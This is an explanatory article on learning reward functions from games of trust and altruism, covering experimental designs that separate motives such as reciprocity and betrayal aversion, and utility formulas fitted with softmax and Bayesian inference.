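# Learning reward functions from games of trust and altruism, and testing whether they carry over to new situations

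## What a reward function learned from a game is, and what it is for

An economic game is an experiment in which people's choices determine how much money they and the other participants take home. Psychologists and economists have used such games since the 1950s to study trust, generosity and punishment. The method is attractive because participants who want to look generous have to give up money to do so.

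More recently, researchers in behavioural economics, machine learning and computational psychiatry (the study of mental disorders through mathematical models of decisions) have worked backwards from participants' choices to a reward function. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or outcome according to how much a player values it. The researchers look for one under which a player would have chosen roughly as the participants did. If they find it, they should be able to forecast what the same people would do with other sums of money, another partner or other rules. Forecasting is the difficult step, because two reward functions can fit the same choices equally well but imply different choices when the game changes.

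### Five games and a kitchen

Most of this work starts from a handful of games. Each has a benchmark, which is what players would do if they cared only about their own payoff (the money or points they earn in the game) and expected the others to care only about theirs. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) derived these benchmarks in *Economic Games* and reported typical results alongside them.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. In experiments, dictators give about 30% on average; roughly a third keep everything and another third give half or more. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, put the average nearer 20%. The amount depends a good deal on the set-up. For example, dictators who first had to earn the money give substantially less.

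In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If both players were selfish, the responder would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would make the smallest one possible. In practice, proposers offer about 40%, and responders almost always reject offers below 10%, giving up their own share to leave the proposer with nothing.

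In the trust game, an investor chooses how much of an endowment to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. In practice, investors tend to send half, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players care only about their own earnings, both should defect, but many people cooperate.

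The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each member chooses how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of members, then divides it equally. With four members and a factor of two, a unit paid in is worth two units to the group but only half a unit to the person who paid it, so a selfish member pays in nothing. According to *The games economists play*, participants in Western countries regularly contribute 40% to 60%. In experiments by Marwell and Ames, first-semester economics graduate students contributed only 20%.

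All of these games reduce a social situation to one or two decisions. For something closer to ordinary life, researchers have turned to Overcooked, a commercial video game about a busy kitchen. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), Carroll and colleagues published a simplified version in 2019 as a testbed for cooperation between humans and AI. Two players move chefs around a grid to fetch onions or tomatoes, fill a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists five standard layouts (cramped room, asymmetric advantages, coordination ring, counter circuit and forced coordination). As their names suggest, the layouts vary in how much room the chefs have and how much they depend on each other.

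When players share a score, helping a partner also raises the helper's own score. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the kitchen so that helping takes time away from a player's own scoring. Each chef stays on one side, keeps a separate score and earns 10 points for every soup delivered within a 60-second round. A soup takes three onions. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has a long walk to fetch each one. The left-hand chef can leave onions for the other on a counter between the two sides, called the "cooperation bridge", but this takes time that could have been spent making soup. In the rounds where the participant had the easy side, the other chef was a computer program, though participants did not know this, and it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. The task is in effect a dictator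 game played over a minute while the participant is busy with other work. The stakes are lower than in most economic games, though, because participants' pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered.

### Payoff and reward

The payoff is what a game pays a player, and the reward is how much the player values the result. Economists usually call the reward "utility", but game theorists, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, often call it "payoff" too, which causes confusion. The payoff and the reward are the same only for a player who cares about nothing except their own money. Fehr and Charness define a person as having social preferences if that person places a positive or negative value on somebody else's payoff. A player in a dictator game who gives away 3 units out of 10 may therefore be choosing the split they value most.

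Payoff and reward can also differ for reasons unrelated to other people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The AI partner had learned during training to cook only onion soup, and it spoiled the tomato soup the player was trying to make.

Thielmann and colleagues reason that people who depart from the selfish prediction either have made a mistake or care about someone else's outcome. Suppose an investor has 10 units and sends 5. The trustee, who started with nothing, receives 15 and returns 5. (In many experiments the trustee also has an endowment, which would change the final sums.) Returning one third is close to the average, so this trustee is ordinary, but their reason for returning the money is still unclear.

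The trustee may have returned 5 units out of fairness, since both players now have 10 and no other return would have made them equal. Or the trustee may be altruistic, valuing money in the investor's hands for its own sake and giving until the next unit seemed better kept. The trustee may also have been repaying trust by restoring the 5 units the investor had risked, in which case the trustee might have kept everything if a computer had made the transfer at random. If the two are going to play again, the trustee may have returned the money to encourage a larger transfer next time. The trustee may also have misread the instructions or picked a number without much thought.

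An experimenter can rule out one of these explanations by having the players meet only once and anonymously. As Fehr and Charness explain, nobody then has a future gain or a reputation to protect. This design does not rule out the other four.

The investor's choices are no easier to interpret, because sending money is poor evidence of kindness. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) analyses an investor who wants only the largest expected payoff and faces a trustee who returns a fixed fraction of the money with a fixed probability. This investor should send everything if the fraction times the probability times the multiplier exceeds 1, and nothing if the product is below 1. If every trustee returned the average 37% of a tripled transfer, the product would be 1.11, and an investor with no goodwill would send all 10 units. Maximising expected payoff doesn't explain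 why an investor would send exactly half, so that choice needs a further explanation, such as a dislike of risk.

### Working back from choices

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that could explain it. A researcher chooses a family of candidate rewards, such as every combination of a weight on one's own payoff, a weight on the other player's payoff and a penalty for inequality. The researcher then works out how a player with each candidate reward would choose, and keeps the candidates that make the observed choices probable.

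The middle step needs an assumption about how people turn values into choices. If we assume the trustee always picks the best option, a single return of 5 eliminates every candidate that ranks some other return higher, so one careless choice can eliminate the correct one. If we assume the trustee picks at random, the return carries no information. A player who always chose the worst option under some reward would also act exactly like a player who always chose the best option under the same reward with its sign reversed. No amount of data could distinguish these two players without the assumption that people more or less pursue what they value.

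The usual compromise is the softmax choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always, with a precision parameter that sets how often. Different preferences can still explain the same choices. A trustee who returns 5 rather than nothing in seven plays out of ten may have a strong preference for returning 5 but choose carelessly, or a weak preference but choose carefully. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe their method as free of any assumption of rationality, but it still makes a weaker one, because it starts from a prior belief about how far the players fall short of the best they could do.

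A kitchen needs more machinery than a single decision, because most of what a chef does matters only for what it leads to. The standard description is a Markov game. It consists of:

- a set of states (where each chef stands, what each is holding, what is in the pot);
- a set of actions for each player;
- the dynamics, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions;
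- a starting state, or a distribution over several;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones;
- a reward function for each player.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward function is unknown. A kitchen that Villin and Dimitrakakis built for simulated chefs has 3,420 states and five actions, four for moving and one for handling objects. The trust game can also be described in terms of states and actions. The investor moves once, the trustee moves once, and the game ends.

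Having several players also complicates the assumption about choice, because how good an action is depends on what the others will do. The researcher therefore has to make an assumption about all the players together. A common one is that they are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player follows the softmax rule given how the others play. Motives are also harder to infer. As Villin and Dimitrakakis observe, the same behaviour could come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate. For example, a chef standing next to the pot may be about to add an onion for a colleague, or may be blocking the colleague's way.

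### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

Behavioural cloning is a much simpler alternative to learning a reward function. It learns how often people took each action in each situation, then chooses actions at the same rates. It requires no theory of motives or assumption about rationality, and it can work very well when new situations closely resemble the old ones.

A clone runs into trouble when the payoffs, the partner or the dynamics change, because it has only the old behaviour to go on. A reward can be optimised again under the new conditions, and the result may be behaviour that nobody has yet observed. For example, four rules exactly fit the choice of the trustee who returned 5 out of 15. The table shows the return that each rule implies when the investor sends more, or when the experimenter doubles the transfer instead of tripling it.

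| Rule for the trustee | 5 sent, tripled | 10 sent, tripled | 5 sent, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the final payoffs equal | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Pay back what the investor sent | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Copy the proportion (one third) | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Copy the amount | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows follow from something the trustee might care about. The last two are clones, and they differ because copying an action also requires deciding what counts as the same action.

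In experiments with people, responders in the ordinary ultimatum game turn down very uneven offers. Fehr and Charness report that when several responders compete for a single offer, such rejections become far rarer and the proposer keeps most of the money. A policy that copied responders in the ordinary game would keep rejecting these offers. A responder who dislikes inequality has much less reason to reject them, because rejecting does not make the payoffs equal if a rival accepts. The same preference, optimised under each game's rules, can therefore produce both patterns. Fehr and Charness caution that this does not prove models with such preferences right, but it does mean that selfish-looking behaviour in one game is compatible with social preferences in another.

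Oliveira and colleagues likewise argue that, in the kitchen, a learned reward can assign values to situations that are similar but not identical to the original ones. If the onion store moves, a chef who values the other chef's having an onion can plan a new route, whereas a cloned chef has only the old route.

A learned reward does not automatically work better than a copy of the demonstrated behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis used demonstrations from simulated chefs who were mildly hostile to one another to try to build an AI partner that could show any chosen degree of altruism. They measured how far a chef's welfare with this partner differed from its welfare with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. Their own method had an error of 0.025, and behavioural cloning had an error of 0.548. An existing reward-learning method, MAMQL, scored 0.450, which is not much of an improvement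 on cloning, and its actions were further from the ideal partner's than the clone's were (0.254 against 0.188). Raising the MAMQL partner's altruism setting did not make the other chef better off, and in some cases made it worse off, because the method had inferred that chef's rewards incorrectly.

One of the two ways a learned reward can fail is by capturing the wrong preference. If a researcher infers that the trustee prefers equality when the trustee was repaying the investor, the learned reward can readily be applied to new situations, but it predicts a return of 15 from someone who will return 10.

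The other failure is a reward that records the situations in the data but contains no preference. In the extreme case, the researcher assigns 1 to returning 5 out of 15 and 0 to everything else. This fits the trustee perfectly, and would still fit if the trustee made the same choice a thousand times. But it only copies the observed choice, so when the trustee has 30 units to divide, every possible return is worth 0. The same mistake is easier to overlook in the kitchen game. A researcher might reward reaching the floor tile beside the bridge, when the players valued the other chef getting an onion. Both rewards can produce the same walk in the original layout, but if the bridge is moved, the tile reward sends the chef to an empty patch of floor.

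## Choosing games that tell trust, altruism, reciprocity and risk apart

Several preferences can produce the same choice, so researchers have to design experiments that can separate them. They usually add a second game that removes one possible motive and leaves everything else the same, then compare what people do in the two games.

The original trust experiment shows why trust, altruism, reciprocity and risk need to be told apart. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) gave both players $10 and tripled whatever the investor sent. A summary of the same title in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics gives the results for 32 pairs of students. Thirty of the 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose investors sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor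 had sent. On average, investors got back 50 cents less than they sent.

Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that investors take it into account. But an investor might also send money out of altruism, since the trustee receives three dollars for every dollar sent, or as a gamble. Whether the investor takes the gamble depends on how likely the trustee seems to share, how much risk the investor will tolerate, and how much the investor would mind if the trustee chose to keep everything. The trustee's motive is just as ambiguous, because altruism, fairness and a wish to repay trust could all lead the trustee to return money.

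### Taking away one player's move

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated some of these motives by running the trust game alongside two dictator games. Thirty-two pairs of University of Arizona students played the trust game by its original rules.

Cox had another 30 pairs play without the trustee's move to find out how much investors would send with no hope of a return. The investor could still send up to $10 and the experimenter still tripled whatever was sent, but the recipient had to keep it all. These investors had no reason to send money unless they wanted the other person to have it. Cox attributes the extra money sent in the full trust game to trust.

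To isolate reciprocity, Cox removed the investor's move instead. He gave 32 new pairs the same sums that the trust-game pairs had held just after the investor's transfer. For example, if an investor had sent $5, one of the new players started with $5 and the other with $25, and the richer player could give some money to the other. The richer player had received no favour to repay. Cox did not tell the new players where their sums came from, in case knowing this led them to repay the original investor's generosity by being kind to someone else.

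Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They recruited the same number of pairs but cut the endowment from $10 to $1. The table gives the averages from both experiments and the shares calculated from those averages.

| | Cox, $10 endowment | Mayo and colleagues, $1 endowment |
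|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $5.97 | $0.62 |
| Sent when nothing could come back | $3.63 | $0.36 |
| Share of sending attributed to trust | 39% | 42% |
| Returned in the trust game | $4.94 | $0.63 |
| Given when the investor had made no choice | $2.06 | $0.54 |
| Share of returns attributed to reciprocity | 58% | 14% |

The result for trust looks solid. All three of Cox's statistical tests showed a significant difference in sending (p = 0.010 in each), and so did the tests in the online version. The result for reciprocity was weaker even in Cox's data, where a comparison of average returns gave p = 0.018, a rank test gave p = 0.061, and a test comparing the whole distributions showed no significant difference. Mayo and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the three tests. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) ran another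 online replication with participants in the United States, and they also reproduced the trust result but not the reciprocity result.

A small sample can miss reciprocity that exists. The standard deviations that Mayo and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 14 cents on their 9-cent difference. Cox's difference would be 29 cents on this scale, which is within the margin of error. Still, after two unsuccessful replications, it would be unwise to build a reward function that assumes reciprocity accounts for more than half of what trustees return.

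The remaining 61% of Cox's sending also can't be read as the share due to altruism, because the motives do not simply add up. Four of the 30 investors who could get nothing back sent all $10. In the trust game they could not have sent more, however much they trusted the trustee. An investor who dislikes inequality would send nothing if nothing could come back, because both players start with $10. In the trust game the same investor might send $10 in the hope that the trustee will split the resulting $40. Cox's subtraction correctly counts this transfer as trust, but the investor is not selfish.

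Giving both players equal starting sums rules out a dislike of inequality as an explanation for the $3.63, because any transfer in the one-way game leaves the sender with less than the recipient. Altruism or a wish to increase the total amount of money could still explain it. In the game without an investor's move, the player who decides usually has more money than the other player, so either altruism or a dislike of inequality could explain the $2.06.

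Cox's method also assumes that people bring the same preferences to all three games. One of the paper's referees suggested instead that each game might trigger a different fairness norm, with its own rule of thumb. Cox left the question to later research. If the referee is right, part of the difference in behavior between two games comes from a change of norm, and a reward function learned in one may not apply in the other.

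The same kind of control works for punishment. Cox describes an ultimatum experiment by Blount (1995) in which responders rejected fewer offers when a random draw had set the offer than when the proposer had chosen it. A dislike of unequal outcomes would be equally strong in both cases, so some rejections of the proposers' offers must have been a response to the proposer. *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior* (Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj) applies the three-game design to the moonlighting game, in which the first player can either give money or take it and the second can reward or punish. Because the second player can punish, the first may be generous out of fear as well as trust.

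### A person or a lottery

What Cox calls trust still combines the investor's beliefs about trustees, tolerance of risk and feelings about being let down. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tried to separate these by comparing a trust decision with a lottery. The first player could take a certain $10, which also gave $10 to the second player, if there was one. Or the first player could take a chance that led either to $15 for each player or to $8 for the first player and $22 for the second.

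The experiment had three versions. In the trust game (31 pairs), the second player chose between the two outcomes. In the "risky dictator game" (29 pairs), a lottery determined the outcome and the second player only received the money. In the third version, 25 people faced the lottery alone. Comparing the two lottery versions shows whether people care what happens to a passive recipient, and comparing the risky dictator game with the trust game shows whether they mind that a person decides rather than a lottery.

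Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for a minimum acceptable probability, which is how likely the $15 outcome would have to be for them to prefer the gamble to a certain $10. The actual probability was fixed separately. In the trust game, it was the fraction of second players who had chosen to share, 29% overall, and the experimenters then used 29% in both lotteries. If a participant's stated minimum was higher than the actual probability, the participant got $10. Otherwise the gamble went ahead.

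Under this rule, participants do best by answering truthfully, because their answer affects only whether they accept the odds, not the odds themselves. Someone who needs a 40% chance but says 60% will miss a 50% gamble they wanted. If they say 20%, they may end up with a 29% gamble they did not want. The answer also should not depend on beliefs about trustees. Two investors who value the outcomes the same way should give the same answer, even if one thinks most strangers are honest and the other thinks most are dishonest.

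A person who cares only about average earnings should ask for a probability of 2/7, or about 29%, because the gamble risks $2 for the chance to gain $5. Participants asked for 37% on average when they faced the lottery alone and 32% in the risky dictator game, but the difference was not significant. Those in the trust game asked for 54%. At that probability the gamble is worth $11.78 on average, so they wanted a premium of $1.78 to depend on a person. The premium in the risky dictator game was 24 cents.

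Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the difference betrayal aversion, meaning that losing money hurts more when another person has chosen to let it happen. They acknowledge that their data also fit a dislike of giving up control, of having to judge a stranger's character, or of gaining money through someone's kindness. They favour betrayal aversion because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had repaid a generous wage with little effort, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. The similar results in the two lotteries are also ambiguous, because altruism makes the gamble more attractive, a dislike of inequality makes it less attractive, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

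*Betrayal Aversion*, a follow-up in six countries by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, again found that people generally asked for better odds when a person rather than chance decided the outcome. However, two laboratory studies with 841 participants, reported in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, found no sign of this. The studies matched the average chance of winning that participants expected in a trust game and a lottery, and participants were more willing to risk their money in the trust game. One explanation is that people feel uneasy about signalling distrust to a stranger, even if they expect the stranger to keep the money.

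The two sets of results may differ because stating a minimum probability is a different task from deciding whether to hand over money. In either case, a model that treats the trustee as a lottery omits a motive, and the evidence does not show whether that motive makes people trust less or more.

### Whether risk-takers trust more

If trusting were mostly gambling, people who tolerate more risk in lotteries would send more in trust games. Economists usually measure risk tolerance by having people choose between gambles and certain sums for real money, while psychologists often ask people how willing they are to take risks or how often they take them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's solitary lottery measures risk tolerance the way economists do, and the higher the probability a person demands, the less risk they tolerate.

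Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) point out that people might take the same average risk in trust games as in games of pure risk, even if different individuals take the risks in each. Houser and colleagues (2010) found that the overall distribution of investments in their trust game differed from that in a similar game of pure risk, and that people's risk attitudes predicted their investments in the risk game but not in the trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe two earlier studies in which choices between lotteries also failed to predict trust, although in one of them, by Eckel and Wilson, a questionnaire on sensation-seeking did predict trust.

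However, *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* (Fehr, 2009) reports that risk preferences and betrayal aversion both help to predict how much people say they trust others in surveys. The null results could also come from poor measurement, since a noisy measure can hide a real link. According to Bagaini and colleagues (2025), past work suggests that measures of risk preference disagree with one another and that only some are reliable. But noise alone does not explain the results of Houser and colleagues well, because their measure was accurate enough to predict behaviour in the risk game.

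People do respond to how risky a particular trust decision is. Krueger and Evans found in *Elements of Trust* that people trusted more when trusting cost less or could bring them more. The safest course is therefore to include a lottery with the same payoffs as the trust game, rather than borrow a risk parameter from an unrelated task. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues take this approach in *Decomposing Trust*, using control games that each remove one or more of the possible motives. They argue that this handles measurement error and overlooked influences better than measuring each trait separately and adjusting for it statistically.

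### Stakes, roles and partners

Participants should play for real money, but the amount may matter less. Investors in Mayo and colleagues' experiment had a tenth as much money as those in Cox's, but sent almost the same proportion (62% against 60%). When they could get nothing back, investors in both experiments sent 36%. The two groups differed in other ways, so some of this agreement may be luck. An experimenter who needs many decisions from each person can pay for one, chosen at random at the end. Participants then have less reason to make up for a selfish choice with a generous one later, although each decision is less likely to cost them anything.

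Cox put each participant in one role in one game, a design feature that Ashraf and colleagues (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. His percentages therefore describe groups and cannot show which investors were trusting and which were generous. Learning an individual's reward function requires that person's choices in several games, preferably in both roles. Someone who sends everything as an investor but returns nothing as a trustee was probably gambling. However, playing one role can affect choices in the other. For example, a participant who has just kept all the money as a trustee may expect other trustees to do the same. Experimenters can limit this by varying the order of the roles and withholding results until the end.

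In live play, a trustee responds only to the amount the investor sent. Six of Cox's 32 trustees received nothing and had no decision to make, and only two received a transfer between $5 and $10. Under the strategy method, trustees say in advance what they would return for every possible transfer, and the experimenter carries out whichever answer applies. With whole-dollar transfers of up to $10, each trustee makes ten decisions instead of at most one. Their responses to transfers that investors rarely make help distinguish between reward functions.

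Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked their trustees to commit in advance in this way, and cite earlier evidence that the strategy method and live play give similar results in the trust game. That may not hold in other settings. In Blount's ultimatum experiment, the way she asked for decisions affected whether responders rejected fewer offers set by an uninvolved person than offers set by the proposer, or about as many. An imagined offer may provoke less anger or gratitude than a real one, so a study of reciprocity should include at least some live decisions.

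To protect anonymity, Cox had participants identify themselves only by letters and collect their pay from locked mailboxes with no experimenter in the room, so they had no one to impress. Repeated play with the same partner provides more data and is closer to ordinary relationships, but it also lets players build reputations and learn whom to trust, as *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* explains. To measure preferences, it is simpler to give participants a new anonymous partner for each decision and keep repeated play for a separate part of the experiment.

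The experimenter should also vary the payoffs widely. Suppose one participant values another person's dollar at 40 cents and a more altruistic participant values it at 90 cents. If the experimenter triples transfers, both will give, because each $1 they give becomes $3, which is worth $1.20 to the first participant and $2.70 to the second. If the experimenter passes transfers on unchanged, neither will give. Using only these two rates would not distinguish the participants. If the experimenter doubles transfers, only the second will give, because the $2 is worth 80 cents to the first and $1.80 to the second.

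Experiments should vary one thing at a time. In Cox's dictator games, 63% of players gave something when it cost them 33 cents to give the other person a dollar, and 41% did when it cost them a full dollar. But the players facing the higher price were also usually richer than their partners, so the comparison does not show the effect of price alone. To estimate altruism and inequality aversion separately, the experimenter has to vary the price of giving and the starting sums independently. The range of options also needs attention, because offering investors an all-or-nothing choice may itself affect reciprocity, as Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields warn in *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games*. A trustee may see a $10 transfer differently if the investor's only alternative was to send nothing.

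The table shows which motives each game can separate, assuming that players are anonymous and meet only once.

| Game or comparison | What it can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, equal starting sums, transfer tripled | Altruism from inequality aversion | Altruism from a wish to increase the total |
| Dictator game, giver starts richer, transfer not multiplied | Concern for the other player from self-interest | Altruism from inequality aversion |
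| Trust game, investor's choice | Little on its own | Altruism, beliefs, risk tolerance and betrayal aversion |
| Trust game, trustee's choice | Self-interest from all other motives | Altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity |
| Trust game against the version with no return | Giving from sending in hope of a return | Beliefs, risk tolerance and betrayal aversion |
| Trust game against the version with no investor's choice | Reciprocity from concern for the outcome | Altruism from inequality aversion |
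| Lottery for oneself | Risk tolerance from social motives | Social motives from one another |
| Lottery alone against lottery with a passive recipient | Concern for the recipient from risk tolerance | Altruism from inequality aversion, which may cancel out |
| Trust game against lottery, using minimum acceptable probabilities | Reluctance to depend on a person from beliefs and risk tolerance | Betrayal aversion from dislike of losing control |
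| Ultimatum game, proposer's choice | Little on its own | Generosity from fear of rejection |
| Ultimatum game, chosen against random offers | Punishing the proposer from disliking the outcome | The proposer's own motives |
| Moonlighting game with its dictator controls | Reward and punishment from concern for the outcome | Beliefs from risk tolerance |
| Prisoner's dilemma or public goods game | Little on its own | Altruism, beliefs about others and a wish to match their cooperation |

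## Writing the reward function and fitting it to single decisions

Once researchers have people's choices from suitable games, they write the reward function as a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as the weight on the other player's payoff, and fit those numbers to the choices. Fitting cannot reveal a motive that the formula leaves out.

### The main formulas

The simplest formula adds some fraction of the other player's payoff to the player's own:

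U = x_i + λ·x_j

Here U is the value of the outcome to the player, x_i is the player's own payoff, x_j is the other player's payoff, and λ is the altruism weight. A selfish player has λ = 0, a player who cares equally about both payoffs has λ = 1, and a spiteful player has a negative λ.

In the running example, the trustee holds 15 units and the investor has 5 left. If the trustee returns r, the trustee ends up with 15 − r and the investor with 5 + r. Each unit returned costs the trustee 1 and gives them λ in satisfaction. A trustee with λ below 1 does best by returning nothing, and a trustee with λ above 1 does best by returning all 15. If λ is 1, every return is equally good. No value of λ makes 5 the single best choice, so this formula can explain a return of 5, which is very ordinary, only as a mistake.

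Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people dislike unequal payoffs:

U = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

"Max" takes the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so at most one of the penalties applies at a time. A player loses α for each unit they are behind and β for each unit they are ahead. Returning one more unit costs the trustee 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β while the trustee is ahead. If β is above 0.5, the trustee keeps returning money until both players have 10. Each further unit would cost 1 and put the trustee 2 units further behind, so the trustee stops after returning exactly 5. If β is below 0.5, the trustee returns nothing.

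Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but below 1. They exclude β = 1 because they find it implausible that a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would be willing to give up $1 to take $1.25 from someone who is ahead. They choose typical values based on ultimatum games, where a responder should reject any share below α/(1 + 2α). For example, someone who insists on at least a third has α = 1. From the usual pattern of offers, they put 40% of people at β = 0.6 and everyone else at 0.25 or 0. If that is right, 40% of trustees in the running example should return exactly 5 and the rest should return nothing.

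The same formula predicts that dictators will give away half or nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% gave something in between. They accept that the data refute this prediction and suggest replacing the linear penalty for being ahead with one that grows faster than the gap. For example, if the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the gap, the trustee's best return is 2.5. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) fitted people's choices and found that sensitivity to inequality did grow more than proportionally with its size.

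None of these formulas takes account of how the other player has behaved. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, added a term for reciprocity:

U = (1 − w)·x_i + w·x_j

The weight w equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind. Either way, it falls by θ if the other player has misbehaved, which roughly means pursuing self-interest at the expense of the common good. Suppose the investor sends only 3, which leaves the trustee with 9 and the investor with 7. A trustee with ρ = 0.6 would return 1 to make the payoffs equal. But if the trustee thinks sending 3 was selfish and θ is 0.2, w falls to 0.4 and the trustee keeps all 9.

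This formula includes the others as special cases when θ = 0. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's version, and setting both ρ and σ to λ/(1 + λ) ranks outcomes exactly as the linear altruist does. A researcher can therefore fit the general formula and see which special case the estimates resemble. However, the reciprocity term only covers bad behaviour. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) also let the weight rise after a kind act, which a formula needs to describe a trustee repaying trust.

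An investor's reward function also needs to account for risk, because investors don't know how much they will get back. The usual way to represent a dislike of risk is to make each extra unit of money worth less than the one before. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) does this with a version of the logarithm, in a model of a game show with prizes from $1 to over $100,000.

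Suppose an investor with 10 units believes that five in six trustees will return half of what they receive and the rest will return nothing. Sending s units leaves the investor with either 10 + 0.5s or 10 − s. The average payoff rises with every unit sent, so an investor who cares only about the average sends all 10. An investor who values the logarithm of the final payoff sends 5. An investor who values the square root, which curves less, also sends 5 if they believe that only 76% of trustees will return half. The transfer alone therefore cannot determine how much the investor's reward function curves, so experimenters add a lottery with known odds.

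### Turning values into probabilities

Under the softmax rule, the probability that a player chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(κ·U(a)) / (the sum of exp(κ·U) over all the options)

where κ is the precision parameter and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If κ is 0, the player picks every option equally often. As κ grows, the player picks the best option more and more reliably. Only differences in value matter, so the rule predicts that people will make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones.

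The size of κ depends on the units of payoff. Charness and Rabin's payoffs were in the hundreds, and their estimate of κ was about 0.015. At that κ, people choose the better of two options 82% of the time when the options' values differ by 100. Doubling every weight in the formula and halving κ would leave the predictions unchanged. A researcher can remove this ambiguity by fixing the weight on the player's own payoff at 1, as the altruism formula does. Stanley and colleagues wanted to estimate that weight, so they added a small penalty on large parameter values instead. Without it, their fitting program often failed to converge.

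The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability the formula gives to all the observed choices together. If each choice depends only on the options in front of the player, the likelihood is the product of the separate probabilities. Since the product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Maximum-likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that give the highest total.

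Charness and Rabin fitted several formulas in this way to 903 decisions by players who moved second or were the only ones to decide. A higher (less negative) log-likelihood means a better fit.

| Formula | Estimates | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | all weights 0 | −593.4 |
| Same weight on the other's payoff throughout | ρ = σ = 0.21 | −574.5 |
| Weight on the other's payoff only when ahead | ρ = 0.42 | −527.9 |
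| Separate weights when ahead and behind | ρ = 0.42, σ = −0.01 | −527.7 |
| Separate weights and reciprocity | ρ = 0.42, σ = 0.02, misbehaviour lowers the weight by 0.11 | −523.1 |

Letting people care about someone who has less than they do improves the fit most. Adding a separate weight for being behind barely helps, and its estimate is close to zero, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts a clearly negative number. Reciprocity improves the fit slightly. But even the best formula is not very good at predicting single choices. Its log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 0.56 for a typical observed choice, against 0.52 for the selfish formula and 0.50 for tossing a coin. This is partly because Charness and Rabin fitted one set of weights to everybody. They also warn that the estimates depend on which games the experimenter includes.

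### Working out one player's motive

When one person has made only a few choices, calculating the probability of each candidate reward is more informative than picking a single best one. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability each candidate had beforehand (the prior) by the probability it gives to the observed choice. The results are then divided by their total so that they add up to 1. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

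Suppose the trustee with 15 units can return 0, 5 or 10, and returns 5. The three candidates are a selfish trustee, an altruist with λ = 0.6, and an inequity-averse trustee with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. They start out equally probable, and each has a precision of 0.5.

For the altruist, returning 0 is worth 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 18, returning 5 is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, and returning 10 is worth 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14. Multiplying by the precision gives 9, 8 and 7. The probability of returning 5 is exp(8) / (exp(9) + exp(8) + exp(7)) = 0.245. The same steps give the following results for the other candidates.

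| Candidate | Value of returning 0, 5 and 10 | Probability of returning 5 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 15, 10, 5 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Altruist | 18, 16, 14 | 0.245 | 0.26 |
| Inequity-averse | 9, 10, −3 | 0.622 | 0.66 |

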